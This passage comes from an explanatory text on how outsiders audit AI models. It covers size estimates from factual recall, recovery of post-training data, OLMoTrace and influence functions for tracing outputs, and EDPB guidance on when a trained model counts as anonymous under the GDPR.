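The ranges are wide because five points of accuracy correspond to a doubling in size. The estimates above a trillion are especially uncertain, since only two of the open models were that large. The method also counts refusals as failures. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.24 trillion, but Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

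Li bases the method on capacity, since a model needs enough parameters to hold the facts it knows. But the facts in the test need very few parameters. A founding year takes about 9 bits, so 1,311 such facts would take about 12,000 bits, which would fit in about 3,300 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. The estimates also assume that a model which knows these facts knows many equally obscure ones. This was evidently true of the open models, but a developer could make it false by training a small model on the test's questions or connecting the model to a database.

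An overseer could check whether a supposedly new model is an old one with some extra training by comparing the two models' wrong answers to obscure questions. Unrelated models will rarely give the same wrong answer, so frequent matches suggest a common origin.

### Recovering what a developer taught a model

Outsiders can sometimes learn about a model's training data as well as its size. In post-training, the stage after pre-training, developers use smaller, carefully chosen datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse dangerous requests. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that open models readily reproduce examples from this stage.

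Most of these recitations are not exact. In one, the model reproduced a maths question and its solution but changed several of the wrong answer options. The two versions had a character similarity of 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for near-exact copies, but a similarity in meaning of 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that counting by characters misses at least nine-tenths of the recoverable examples. But their measure is broader than memorization as defined here, because a model that has learned the general style of a dataset might also produce questions very close to some of the originals.

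The recovered data was good enough to train another model. The researchers trained one copy of the OLMo 2 7B base model on the original post-training data and another on about 930,000 recovered examples. The copy trained on recovered examples did about as well on a test of general knowledge (60.5% against 61.2%) and better on GSM8K (78.5% against 73.8%), but much worse on a test of following instructions (50.3% against 66.2%).

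Models even recited questions used in reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and doesn't directly reward copying the question. In one model, the probability of generating some training questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during this stage, and Barbero and colleagues don't know why.

An overseer might welcome this kind of leakage, because the recovered examples could show what a developer had trained a model to do. But the developer would lose a trade secret, and if the examples included conversations with real customers, recovering them would also breach those customers' privacy. The study covers only open models, and Barbero and colleagues expect closed ones to be harder to attack.

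### Tracing an answer to its source

Developers can also help overseers connect a model's answers to its training data. *OLMoTrace*, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, traces a model's output through trillions of training tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It looks for the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them (*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, 2026).

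The tool is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Because the list is sorted, each comparison rules out half of the remaining positions, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 comparisons.

Exact matching has a weakness that is especially serious for computer code. If a model copies a program but renames its variables, each new name interrupts the match. The fragments that still match are short and occur in many documents, so the true source may no longer rank first. In the code study, *OLMoTrace* did better than the rival method on pieces of 7 tokens but much worse on pieces of more than 15.

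Even an exact match shows only where the words occur, and a famous quotation may occur in thousands of documents. *Influence functions* estimate what difference a particular document made. For a training example z and a model's answer y, the estimate is

rise in the loss on y if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g_y · H⁻¹g_z

Here n is the number of training examples, and g_y and g_z are the gradients for the answer y and the example z. H is a table of the loss's curvature in every direction. If the two gradients point the same way, training on z made the answer more likely. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions where the average curvature is low, which Goodfire's edit removed as likely memorization.

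The formula estimates the result of the experiment behind counterfactual memorization without retraining the model. It is exact only for very small changes to a model whose training has fully converged, and large language models don't meet these conditions. For a model with a billion parameters, H would also have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

Private training makes this kind of tracing less useful because it limits each record's effect on the model, which is what influence functions estimate. In the first hospital's network, no single record would stand out as the source of its tendency to underrate women's pain. An auditor would have to add up the influence of groups of records and know which groups to try.

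Tracing also discloses training data. A tool that displays matching documents shows the user everything in them, including the names of any people they mention. Even a tool that hides the documents makes membership inference trivial for exact text, because a long match shows the text was in the training data and a failed search shows it wasn't. This does little harm for OLMo, whose training data is already public. For a hospital's model, each successful trace could expose a patient's record. The hospital could let only auditors use the tool, or have it name the type of source without showing the text, but the second option would make the tool much less useful to an auditor.

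### When a model counts as anonymous

European regulators have had to decide what evidence would show that a model no longer contains personal data. This matters to developers because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which answers questions from the Irish regulator, concludes that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case.

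The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of personal data being extracted or disclosed is insignificant for every person in the training data. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that the model is now anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect whether using it is lawful.

The opinion lists several kinds of evidence that regulators may consider:

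- how the developer selected and filtered the training data
- whether training included differential privacy or steps to reduce overfitting
- the results of tests against known attacks
- the ratio of training data to parameters

None of them is conclusive. The ratio is a fair guide to average risk, but a few people can be highly exposed even when the average risk is low, as in the medical classifiers. A good ratio therefore can't show that a model meets a test that applies to every person. Differential privacy is better evidence because its limit also applies to every record, but the opinion doesn't specify what value of ε would be strict enough.

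The opinion notes that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks the developer tried. It also tells regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as queries. Output filters may therefore help less if outsiders can get the weights, and a regulator may demand stronger evidence for a public model than for one that only employees can use. The developer has to supply this evidence. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has failed to meet its obligations.

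In July 2026, the board published a broader draft on anonymous data, EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft would treat data as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other records about them, or infer something specific about them. Data that fails any of these three criteria would need further analysis. According to Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026), a law firm's summary, the third criterion covers generative models that leak training data in response to queries.

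Under the draft, whether information is personal can also depend on who has it. This follows a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court. The same information may be personal for a hospital that can identify its patients and anonymous for a research institute that can't. But if the institute is likely to pass the information on to someone who might be able to identify the patients, it is personal for the institute too. This would make it hard for a developer to argue that freely downloadable weights are anonymous merely because most people who download them lack the skill to extract personal data.

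Under the draft, a contract that forbids people to identify anyone doesn't count as a legal prohibition, and the EDPB cautions against assuming that those people have no motive to try. It also recommends repeating the assessment from time to time, because attacks improve. For example, longer prompts alone extracted far more of *Beloved* from the same model. If a similar improvement exposed patients' records, a model could stop being anonymous without any change to its weights.

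The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. Freshfields expects the main points to remain in the final version, but the EU is considering changes to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

Regulators can apply all these rules to a model that nobody understands. They might well find the first hospital's network anonymous because of its very strict privacy guarantee, without ever learning how it handles women with chest pain.

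### Auditors and records

An auditor who wanted to investigate that tendency would benefit from access to both the weights and the training data. They could look for its cause in the weights and find the 5,000 ratings in the data. But the weights would also let them try stronger extraction attacks, and the data would show them patients' records directly. The draft's list of people who might identify someone includes rogue employees and cybercriminals, so every extra copy of the data adds to the risk.

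Privacy law doesn't rule out such an audit. Under the draft guidelines, information that is personal for the hospital is also personal for an auditor who works on its behalf, so the auditor has to protect it. An independent auditor's duties depend on whether that auditor could identify the patients.

The hospital could reduce the risk by running the auditor's analyses on its own computers and returning only summary figures, such as the average urgency rating for women with chest pain. But summary figures can still reveal information about individuals. Freshfields gives an example in which a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and other reports show that five of them earn €480,000 in total. Subtraction shows that the sixth earns €70,000. An auditor allowed to request many summary figures could work out a single patient's data in the same way, so the hospital would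 have to restrict the questions or add noise to the answers.

Documentation involves less conflict, because much of what both sides need to know about a dataset isn't about any individual. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July, suggests that developers inventory the data they plan to collect, exclude sites that typically contain certain kinds of data, and record dates. The documentation sought in the 2024 opinion also includes the web addresses of sources and a description of the privacy measures for each.

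These records would help a privacy regulator find out which sources might contain Maria Lind's address. An overseer could use them to check whether a benchmark's website was among the sources, or to choose test questions written after the newest data. For the first hospital, an inventory might list "emergency urgency ratings by staff", which would give an auditor a reason to compare the ratings for men and women. The auditor would still have to test the network to see whether it had learned the difference.
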